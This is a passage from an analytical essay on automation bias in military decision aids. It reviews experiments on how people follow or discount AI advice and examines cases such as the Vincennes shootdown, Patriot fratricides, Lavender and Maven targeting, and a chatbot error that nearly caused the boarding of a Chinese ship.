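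Accountability can also make decisions worse. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla point out in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people who anticipate the preferences of whoever will judge them may make worse decisions. If a captain expects the reviewing admiral to admire an attack, having to explain the decision could strengthen the reward for boldness. If the admiral will question only decisions that go against the aid, the captain's safest choice is to follow it, as the models of blame predicted.

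An aid can also weaken the feeling of responsibility that accountability is meant to create. Cummings raises this concern about military systems in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*. The concern fits Skitka's first experiment, in which students who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. That is only a correlation, but it is a reason for the screen to record the captain's own assessment and not just a click on "accept".

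### An aircraft task in nine countries

Recent experiments have replaced the prompt with advice given after the person answers. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They practised on five aircraft, with feedback, and then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more, with some features partly or wholly hidden.

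After most of these answers, participants got advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They could then keep or change their answer. The survey also described the source as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or still undergoing it. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people to rely on AI most when they knew a little about it, a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they understand. Their index of AI background combined experience, familiarity and a short quiz. In their statistical model, people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people in the middle and 16% for those with the highest scores.

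These figures count changes after any AI advice, right or wrong, so the curve shows how easily people were swayed, not how often they were misled. The curve is also uncertain for high scores, which few people had. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

The participants also had little reason to trust their own judgment. In practice, they identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft (53%), when guessing would give about 50%. Someone that close to guessing loses almost nothing by taking advice. A trained watch officer has more to lose, so their willingness to change an answer matters more.

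### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. For comparison, they took the 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. To see who made which error, they looked at the easier rounds, in which a participant could check the AI's advice against the picture:

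| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to match wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not change their answer after right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Both percentages are shares of all rounds, including those in which the error in question was impossible. For rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as AI background and practice scores. The cadets were clearly less prone to over-deference.

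The figures for correct advice, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, are much less informative because they seem to include people who had nothing to change, since their answer already agreed with the AI. About half the cadets' rounds, or 258, would have had correct advice. If cadets identified 77% of those aircraft unaided, as they did in practice, about 199 of their answers already matched the advice, and they corrected 29 of the other 59 and kept 30.

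By the same estimate, the civilians, who got only 52% right in practice, kept about 304 of 382 wrong answers. So when correct advice contradicted their own answers, cadets may have rejected it about half the time and civilians about 80% of the time. The practice rounds had no time limit, so the cadets probably did worse in the real ones, which would narrow the gap. Even so, the published percentages, 44.4% and 45.1%, can't show that the two groups discounted advice equally.

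The cadets still seem to have erred more often by discounting the AI's advice than by following it. By this estimate, they gave up a right answer for wrong advice only about one time in ten. Discounting the advice was also sensible in this experiment, because the researchers varied the AI's accuracy at random and it was right only about half the time. A cadet who could identify 77% of the aircraft did best to ignore it. Nobody had told the cadets that the AI was wrong so often, and some had read that it was thoroughly tested.

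#### What "confidence" meant

Cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the source was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether the source was an AI or a human made little difference to them. Civilians changed almost the same share under both descriptions, 11.7% and 11.4%. A summary table in the same paper gives overall rates about twice as high, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact percentages.

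Kahn and colleagues call the well-tested source "high-confidence" and treat the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested system more is generally sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to accuracy. The description also applied to the system as a whole. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reported that cadets looked at "the tool's own confidence indicators", but the cadets never saw a probability for a particular aircraft, so the study doesn't show how they would respond to a label such as "enemy, 0.7".

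The headline's claim about training is also premature, because nobody compared trained cadets with untrained ones. The cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, and ChatGPT was released in between. They were also volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited took part. Horowitz himself told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

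The study's most important limitation for a service that rewards boldness is that cadets gained nothing by calling an aircraft an enemy. They got a tiny amount of course credit for finishing the survey, whatever they answered. The main results also combine advice that an aircraft was hostile with advice that it was friendly, so a tendency to accept only the "hostile" advice would not show up.

#### What officers say about trusting AI

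Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, has surveyed cadets and serving officers about their trust in AI. According to Kahn and colleagues, his work shows that some military groups trust AI in theory but remain conservative about how to use and supervise it. The West Point cadets had similarly mixed views. They were more enthusiastic than the civilians about AI's benefits but more worried about its dangers. They also tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians tended to agree.

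Such attitudes may not predict behaviour. In the statistical model comparing cadets with civilians, participants' general trust in AI was not reliably related to whether they followed wrong advice. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine also had sensible attitudes. Designers can use Lushenko's surveys to learn what kinds of system officers would welcome, but they have to watch officers use an advisory to learn whether officers will check it.

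### Why people keep a wrong answer

People discount advice even when they have a strong reason to get the answer right. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players competed in teams that each had two AI teammates. On some questions, the team agreed on an answer, saw each AI's answer with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer for points. Teams did not adopt a correct AI answer 3.9% of the time, and replaced their own correct answer with an AI's wrong one 1.7% of the time.

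The teams did worst when the AIs disagreed. If one AI repeated the team's wrong answer, the team failed to switch to the correct answer 64.5% of the time. More skilled teams were especially prone to this. A captain with two aids could make the same mistake by taking one aid's agreement as confirmation, although aids trained on similar data may share an error.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online experiment in which people judged whether statements were true, with the help of calibrated AI probabilities. When the AI was nearly certain, participants were right less often than they would have been by copying it. The cause was not distrust of the AI, since they gave about the right weight to its probability but too much to what they thought they knew themselves.

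An invented example shows why the cause matters. Suppose that half of all contacts are hostile, and that a captain's own observations favour "harmless" by 3 to 1. The aid, using separate information, favours "hostile" by 9 to 1. Combining the two gives odds of 3 to 1 that the contact is hostile, or a probability of 0.75. Two captains could both arrive at 0.50 instead:

| Captain | Weight given to own observations | Weight given to the aid | Probability of "hostile" with the aid | Without the aid |
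|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 3 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Overrates own observations | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Underrates the aid | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Two captains may wrongly reject an aid's advice, one because they underrate the aid and the other because they overrate their own judgment. They behave the same way when using the aid. Showing them its excellent record would help only the captain who underrates it. The overconfident captain, who also makes mistakes without the aid, needs to see how often their own judgments have been wrong. Military and security officials are badly overconfident in their own estimates, so overconfidence may be common among the people who would use such an aid.

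#### Two experiments with radiologists

Evidence from doctors using AI is inconclusive. In a 2023 experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The researchers attributed this to radiologists giving the AI too little weight. The radiologists also treated its predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

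This second error can make people too certain when they agree with an aid. If a captain and an aid both judge from the same blurred photograph that a boat is carrying missiles, their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than one judgment alone. An aid could reduce this problem by stating its sources, for example "based on the photograph you are viewing".

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found the opposite error, following wrong advice, in the same year. They gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, even inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to about 20%. The most experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

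The two findings are compatible because a captain can underrate the aid and still be misled by it. In the invented example, the captain who underrates the aid still moves from 0.25 to 0.50 because of it, which is a move in the wrong direction if the aid is wrong. Telling this captain to trust the aid less would reduce the harm from wrong advice but make the captain underrate good advice even more. Reducing both errors requires evidence about which advisories are more likely to be wrong.

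### When displayed confidence helps

A confidence score for each case ought to help people judge when to follow an AI's advice, but the results have often been disappointing. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reviews several attempts. In one, by Zhang and colleagues, people accepted more of an AI's recommendations when its displayed confidence was higher, as they should. Their decisions still did not improve, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them.

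Suppose an aid is right in 90% of the 80 cases where it shows high confidence and in 60% of the 20 where it shows low confidence. A captain who always follows it gets 72 + 12 = 84 right. A captain who takes over the 20 low-confidence cases and judges 75% of them correctly gets 72 + 15 = 87. But one who judges only 55% of them correctly gets 72 + 11 = 83, slightly worse than if the screen had shown no confidence scores and the captain had always followed the aid. Even when the scores are accurate, taking over the low-confidence cases helps only if the captain judges them better than the aid does.

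Confidence scores can also fail because they don't separate right answers from wrong ones. In the trivia tournaments, when a team and its AI disagreed, picking the more confident side did little better than chance. A person needs the score in these disagreements, but an aid with a good overall record can still be useless in them if its confidence mostly separates easy questions, on which everyone agrees, from hard ones.

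In a study of 210 people, Poelitz and colleagues tested AI messages that express doubt. Participants watched recordings of a puzzle in which an AI placed pieces according to a partner's instructions. Without seeing the board, they judged from the AI's messages whether it had picked the right piece. With the AI's usual messages, they accepted 78% of its wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong.

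The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece and, on wrong moves only, a hedge. Acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36%, while participants still accepted 74% of the right ones. However, placing the hedges this way required knowing which moves were wrong. The researchers also tried placing them according to the AI's own uncertainty. Given one wrong move and one right one, the AI was more uncertain about the wrong one only about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Participants deferred to these hedges too, but their decisions did not improve. Badly placed hedges can do harm, because rejecting a mostly reliable aid's advice at random adds more errors than it removes.

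Hedging sometimes works outside such ideal conditions. In a 2024 experiment, Kim and others had 404 people answer medical questions and reported that first-person hedges like "I'm not sure" improved accuracy somewhat, apparently because people followed fewer wrong answers. Hedges may help people more when they can look something up than when they can only guess. Poelitz and colleagues cite Kim's experiment as one where such hedges made people accept fewer answers but, contrary to what Kim's team reported, didn't improve accuracy.

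In a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people who made every decision themselves did significantly better when they saw the AI's calibrated probability than when they had no AI. Those shown three levels instead, equivalent to "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", did about as well. Most of the benefit came from cases where the AI was nearly certain. In uncertain cases, its probability added little to what people could work out alone.

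The pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's icing simulator also benefited from seeing the aid's confidence updated, and they could feel how the aircraft responded and change course. Together, these experiments suggest that displayed confidence improves decisions when it is lower where the aid is more likely to be wrong, and when the reader can respond usefully to a low figure. A captain might send a helicopter, ask a lookout or wait five minutes. A captain who can do none of these can only follow the aid or go against it, and going against advice that is 60% likely to be right will usually be a mistake.

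#### Probabilities when the stakes are unequal

Most of these tasks, however, treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad, so probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 call for the same answer. Commanders rarely face equal stakes. In the worked example where an attack is worth making only above 0.60, a captain should hold back at 0.55 and attack at 0.95, even with nothing to add to the aid's assessment. The experiments may therefore understate how useful a probability is to a commander whose threshold is right.

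One small experiment did involve unequal stakes. In the undergraduate thesis *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao put 113 people through five imagined nuclear crises with North Korea. In the last one, the early-warning data suggested little danger, but an AI system gave a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended striking first. Of the participants who had seen the system perform well in the four earlier crises, 31.4% launched a nuclear attack, compared with 8.8% of those who had no AI.

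In a third group, the system had given one absurdly high warning in an earlier crisis. Only 9.1% of these participants launched, so a single visible failure seems to have stopped them from deferring to the system. This fits with earlier work by Rechkemmer and Yin (cited by Poelitz and colleagues), which found that the accuracy people observe affects whether they accept advice more than the confidence an AI states. But Tao tested only a false warning, and the same participants might also have ignored a true one, which would be discounting.

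The high launch rate in the thesis also comes from about a dozen people, and most participants reported no relevant expertise. The experiment did not test the recommendation without the 67%, or the same advice from a human, so it is unclear what persuaded people to launch. Still, the result is a warning about putting a probability and a recommendation to attack on the same screen. The participants who launched had nothing to gain from being bold, and a commander who wants to attack could cite both the probability and the recommendation.

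## Reports from systems in use

Investigators, journalists and monitoring groups have described several real operations that went badly, where the stakes were higher than in these experiments. Their accounts have no control group, and few record what the screen showed about uncertainty. But they show how doubtful judgments passed from one person to the next, and much of the doubt seems to have been lost in those exchanges.

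### The airliner over the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. The airliner left 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes after the cruiser's radar first detected it, the crew fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

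The cruiser had a new combat system, Aegis, which tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles against them. Aegis also recorded its data, so investigators could compare the crew's memories with what the computers had held at each second. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry and reported the differences in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988):

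| | What crew members reported or remembered | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft type | Iranian F-14 fighter | None, until the crew entered "F-14" |
| Transponder code | A military code and a general one | The general one only |
| Height just before firing | About 7,800 feet and descending | About 12,400 feet and climbing |
| Speed | 445 to 450 knots | About 380 knots |

The captain, Will Rogers, never saw a probability that the aircraft was hostile. The crew first labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as ships in the Gulf were ordered to do for every aircraft from Iran. An operator then queried its transponder, a radio that answers with an identifying code. He had aimed his equipment at the runway and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away, so the military code he received probably came from an aircraft on the ground. The crew associated that code with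 Iranian F-14s, and the operator announced an F-14.

A colleague then added "F-14" to the aircraft's symbol on the large screens. Anyone who looked up after that saw the name of a fighter, with nothing to show that the identification was based on one brief reply.

The large screens could show an aircraft's position, course and speed, but its current height appeared only on a small text display at each console. Rogers didn't usually read his, because he thought his operators were better trained to do it. His large screen was showing the gunboats. In the last half minute before Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer called out that the aircraft was descending. The captain's main adviser on air threats had the correct height on his console but passed the report on without checking it. He told the investigators that he had "no reason to doubt" his operators.

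Nobody has fully explained why the crew reported a descent. Fogarty's medical advisers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced that an attack is coming distort new information to fit. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have mixed up range and height. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, instead attributes the error to a reused track number. The ship had first labeled the airliner 4474, then switched to the number another ship was using for it, and 4474 passed to an American jet that was descending far away. When Rogers asked about the airliner as 4474, he received accurate information about the jet instead.

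The investigation's timeline partly supports Cox. About two minutes before the missile launch, one of the cruiser's operators called up the new 4474 for five seconds. That jet was flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed crew members later remembered for the airliner. However, the investigators ruled out one kind of mix-up on the data link between ships, and they traced the 7,800-foot figure to the airliner's height as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit. Stress, a bad numbering scheme and faulty memory may all have contributed.

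#### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

The investigation doesn't support the common claim, repeated in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), that Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew ignored it. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. The ship's radar operators couldn't even judge the size of a contact.

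Aegis recorded a steady climb and a general transponder code, which any aircraft can send. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* describes the code as the unique code of a commercial airliner. But the investigation found that Navy ships in the Gulf had too little current information about the codes airlines used, so the crew might not have recognised it.

The Vincennes incident is a poor example of automation bias. Aegis gave no advice about whether the aircraft was hostile, so Captain Rogers had none to follow or reject. The crew did disregard correct data about the aircraft's altitude and transponder code, which resembles discounting, while Rogers deferred too much to his staff. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers.

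Automation bias may have had more influence on another ship. Commander David Carlson of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, decided that the aircraft was not a threat. According to Cox, he kept this to himself because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than he had. Cox also says that Carlson had recognised the aircraft as an airliner. The investigation records different reasons for his judging it not a threat, including that it wasn't heading for his ship and that F-14s had little ability to attack ships, so he may still have believed it was a fighter.

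#### Whether a better display would have helped

Rogers's superiors disagreed about how much the false report that the aircraft was descending mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. He still recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and the Navy's TADMUS programme later built a display that plotted altitude over time.

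Crowe put more weight on other facts, such as the aircraft's failure to answer radio warnings. But that silence was weak evidence. According to a Navy report cited in the Naval Institute's case study, only one warning was clear enough that the pilot could not have thought it was meant for someone else. USS Sides sent it 40 seconds before the launch. If, say, 90% of attackers and 80% of airliners would have ignored such warnings, silence should have raised the odds of an attack by only an eighth.

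The label "assumed enemy" probably did more harm than the missing height. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 report, the captain would have had to treat an unidentified, assumed hostile aircraft in the same way. Under that rule, a contact with a 0.1 probability of being hostile gets the same label as one with 0.9, and the captain needs proof before he can hold fire. One officer stood up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it, but the large screens still labelled the aircraft "F-14". Crist later ordered the labelling rule corrected.

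### The captain's reputation and his medal

Rogers had a reputation for boldness before that day. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reported that Carlson, writing in a naval magazine in 1989, said the Vincennes had been "consistently aggressive" and that officers in the area called it "Robo Cruiser". Cox confirms the nickname and adds that Rogers repeatedly lobbied his admiral for a more active role. RealClearHistory's *Iran Airliner Shootdown* (2018) portrays him as never having been under fire and longing to see action, in a command that seemed sure to make him an admiral.

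The captain's boldness probably mattered most before the airliner took off. That morning he moved his ship 50 miles off its assigned station to get nearer to the gunboats, and a superior sent him back. When a gunboat then fired near his helicopter, he turned back at full speed and crossed into Iranian waters against standing orders. As a result of the battle that followed, he was under an airline route with less than four minutes to assess an approaching aircraft. A better display of the airliner's height would not have changed those earlier choices.

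Rogers was more careful about the aircraft itself. He had permission to fire at 20 miles if the aircraft ignored warnings, but waited until it was about 10 miles away. Fogarty took this as evidence that Rogers understood how serious the decision was.

Fogarty recommended no punishment and found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. Rogers kept his command until 1989, and the Los Angeles Times' *Rogers Steps Down as Vincennes Skipper* reported that he received the Legion of Merit, a high military honour, as he left. Critics have described the medal as a reward for shooting down an airliner, but Cox calls it an end-of-tour award, which captains often get for completing a command. It therefore shows only that the mistake didn't stop him from receiving the usual honour. The service also treated others leniently. Investigators faulted his air-defence adviser for not verifying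 the information he passed on, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported, and the defence secretary had one administrative censure withdrawn.

Officers in the Gulf could compare this with what had happened to the captain of USS Stark. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship had not fired at the jet, and the Navy reprimanded its captain and removed him from command. New rules then stressed that captains did not have to wait for an attack before responding. The Stark's captain lost his career after failing to fire, while the other captain kept his after firing at the wrong aircraft. The cases differ in other ways, because investigators blamed the Stark's captain for poor preparation as well as for holding back. Still, protecting captains from blame rewards boldness, and these cases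 are better evidence of that reward than the medal is.

### Friendly aircraft over Iraq

Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, can classify what its radar detects, a judgment that Aegis left to its crew. It can then either fire by itself or wait for an operator to approve. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries misclassified and shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the Patriot incidents that year, an operator had confirmed the system's mistaken classification.

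The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. According to a British board of inquiry, the criteria for that class were very broad because they had to cover many models from around the world, and the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. Such broad criteria were a reason to doubt the classification, but the published accounts don't describe any indication of how well the Tornado fitted them.

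Friendly aircraft also greatly outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared about 41,000 coalition flights with nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks. Suppose 10,000 of those flights passed within range of a battery, and Patriot recognised all nine missiles but mistook one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. It would raise ten false alarms and nine true ones. An operator who knew that the system correctly identified 99.9% of aircraft might trust every alarm, even though fewer than half would be true.

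Firing might still be the right choice at those odds. If a missile would kill 20 people at the battery and a mistaken shot would kill a crew of two, firing minimizes expected deaths whenever the probability of a missile is above 2/22, or 9%. But an operator who knows that the probability is 47% has more reason to look for a third choice, such as switching off the radar that an anti-radiation missile would home in on.

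The Army had discouraged operators from questioning the system. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said its training stressed drills over judgment. Kahn and colleagues quote a description of operators who became biased towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." These operators deferred too much, since the crowded sky gave them a reason to doubt the system, but their deference was partly Army policy. Crews that train to stop missiles with seconds to spare learn that delay is the worse mistake, and they may act on that lesson even in a war where most of the aircraft overhead are friendly.

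### Lavender and a known error rate

Operators in the Patriot cases apparently didn't know how often the system was wrong. The Israeli army, however, reportedly knew the error rate of Lavender, a system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender for an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine. They said it rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

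According to the officers, about two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had marked and found that about 90% had links to Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the system. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. That check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man with the same name as a militant.

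If the 10% error rate had applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the officers said the length of the list depended on the rating threshold the army chose. A lower threshold adds people with lower ratings, who are more likely to be civilians, so an error rate measured at one threshold is weak evidence of the rate at another.

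An analyst also could not use an average to decide which names to check. If half the people on a list have a 0.99 probability of being militants and half have 0.81, the average is 0.90, but nearly all the mistakes are in the 0.81 group.

The 90% figure also covered only whether the man was a militant. The officers said the army often struck men in their homes and that sometimes the man wasn't there when the bomb fell, so the chance of hitting a militant was even lower. The figure didn't account for harm to his family and neighbours either.

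The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. In another contrary account, commanders set the level of confidence they would accept, and analysts only applied it. The officers' own testimony about changing the threshold fits this account. An analyst who approves a doubtful name in 20 seconds has deferred too much to the system. But if commanders knew that one name in ten was wrong and chose to go ahead, the objection is to their threshold, which would not have changed if they had been shown the same number more clearly.

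### An old entry in a database

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, the Maven Smart System reportedly supported more than 1,000 strikes. That averages one every 86 seconds, although staff would have prepared many of the targets before the war. One strike that day hit a school in Minab, Iran, and reportedly killed more than 120 children.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a September 2026 article drawing on Bloomberg reporting, describes what is known about the cause. American military databases still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, although it was operating as a school. The United States has not officially accepted responsibility, but Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The Pentagon has not published its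 investigation.

It is therefore unclear what Maven showed about the site and whether anyone saw a reason to doubt it. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select targets by itself and that human commanders decide on strikes. If the site's entry looked like every other entry, the commander who approved the strike relied on bad information but did not over-defer to the system, because there was no warning to ignore. If the age of the entry or the presence of children was visible and nobody acted on it, that was over-deference. The unpublished investigation might settle which of these happened.

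An outdated database entry differs from a classifier's mistake because the entry can be completely certain when someone writes it and false a few years later, with no change in its text. A probability calculated from the entry would have the same problem unless the calculation allowed for the entry's age. If every entry were right at the start and 3% of military sites changed to civilian use each year, about 26% of unrevised entries would be wrong after ten years.

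Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and the software company Palantir have since made dozens of changes. Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more open-source information about civilian activity and stricter reviews of planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. Outside information matters because an old entry checked only against the same database will match it.

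But Maven still can't correct the official databases, so a site that an analyst clears today could reappear as a target on another list. Flags also take time to resolve. If Maven flagged 5% of 1,000 targets, analysts would have 50 to investigate in a day, and a commander under pressure to keep up the pace might treat flags as a formality. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could cause another such strike. The reports don't show how many flags the new version has raised or how many strikes commanders have cancelled because of them.

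### A chatbot's answer in a standard format

Another mistake during the same war nearly led to a confrontation with China. An American intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts connected to a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) retells CNN's account, which relies on four people who knew about the episode.

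An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

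The second use of AI, to reformat the claim as a standard report, probably hid the doubt more than the first. Someone who reads an answer in a chat window knows where it came from and may ask for the source. Someone who reads a standard report, with its expected headings and official wording for probability and confidence, will reasonably assume that an analyst has weighed the evidence. The reformatting made the claim look checked without adding any evidence about the cargo.

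A probability from the chatbot might not have helped, because attaching 95% to its false reading would have made the report look even more convincing. A plain statement of origin would have been more useful, such as "a chatbot identified the cargo; no analyst has compared this with the manifest". That statement would have to stay attached to the claim when someone summarised or reformatted the report.

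The officers who acted on the report deferred to it too much only if they had some reason to doubt it, and its format may have removed the most obvious reason. Sending aircraft early could have been sensible, because aircraft can turn back. A commander can reasonably launch them at a lower probability than would justify boarding a foreign ship, and use the flight time to check the report. The danger is that each preparatory step makes the next one easier to order, especially for a commander who would get credit for an interception and none for calling one off. The published accounts don't explain what prompted the closer look, so it may have been a routine safeguard or luck.

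CNN also found that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying information produced by AI. Different organisations use different systems and safety procedures. An officer who receives a report from another command therefore can't assume its author checked AI output the way the officer's own staff would.

### Counting deaths in Somalia

All these cases begin with a known mistake. A study of American strikes in Somalia tried to look at a whole campaign instead. It used records from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm and has tracked alleged American strikes there since 2007. According to Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, Maven's early image-recognition software arrived at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. The study compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was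 Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures:

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rest came from more deaths per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain, because the first period had only 64 strikes and a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

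Maven was supposed to help the military find more targets faster, so it could have contributed to the increase in strikes, but the rules for strikes had also changed. In March 2017 President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before then, a strike there required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration relaxed these conditions and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also used private contractors more.

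In effect, the government had lowered the decision threshold, which would bring more strikes and more mistakes even with the same information. The study's first period includes about nine months under the looser rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules or of Maven.

The study can't separate them because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi acknowledges other causes and writes that significant conclusions about AI's role are almost impossible to draw. Shabibi's firmer claim, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, is fair. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but Bot Mutiny's account of the reply includes no figures.

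According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers first trained the software on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

A correct detection can still contribute to a wrong decision. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle near the compound that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, though the military rejected his claim of civilian harm. If he was telling the truth, the detection was correct, but the decision to treat the people in the vehicle as hostile was a mistake.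 A high confidence score for "vehicle" would have been accurate but would not have measured how likely they were to be hostile.

### Missing denominators

Nobody can calculate an aid's error rate from these reports, because they lack the full record of advisories and outcomes. Even a perfectly calibrated aid that gave a 0.95 probability to each of 1,000 targets would be wrong about roughly 50 of them, and one of those might be a school. A terrible mistake can therefore come from an aid that works as promised, and may be evidence that the accepted risk was too high.

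News reports over-represent failures, as the archives of intelligence estimates do. Reporters have no story when an operator overrules Patriot and a friendly aircraft lands safely. Discounting is also under-reported, because outsiders usually learn that a captain dismissed a correct warning only when the enemy then attacks. The cases in this section are mostly attacks on the wrong target because those leave wreckage and witnesses, so they can't show that over-deference is more common than discounting.

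These reports also can't establish whether a different display would have changed the outcome. The Vincennes investigators had second-by-second data and sworn testimony, and two senior officers still disagreed about whether the captain would have fired if he had known the aircraft was climbing. For Minab and the Chinese ship, the public doesn't even know what was on the screen.

The changes to Maven could provide better evidence if the military logged each flag, what the commander saw and ordered, and what the target proved to be. Analysts would also have to investigate a random sample of targets that Maven had not flagged, including some that commanders chose not to strike. Without that sample, they would know how often the flags were right but not how many mistakes Maven had failed to flag.

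## What AI systems can say about their own uncertainty, and proposals for saying it

Without a full log of advisories and outcomes, a commander who reads "missile launcher, 0.84" has to judge the number by how the aid produced it and how well similar numbers matched outcomes in tests. An image classifier calculates its score while choosing a label. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can instead write a percentage the way it writes any other text.

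### Where a classifier's number comes from

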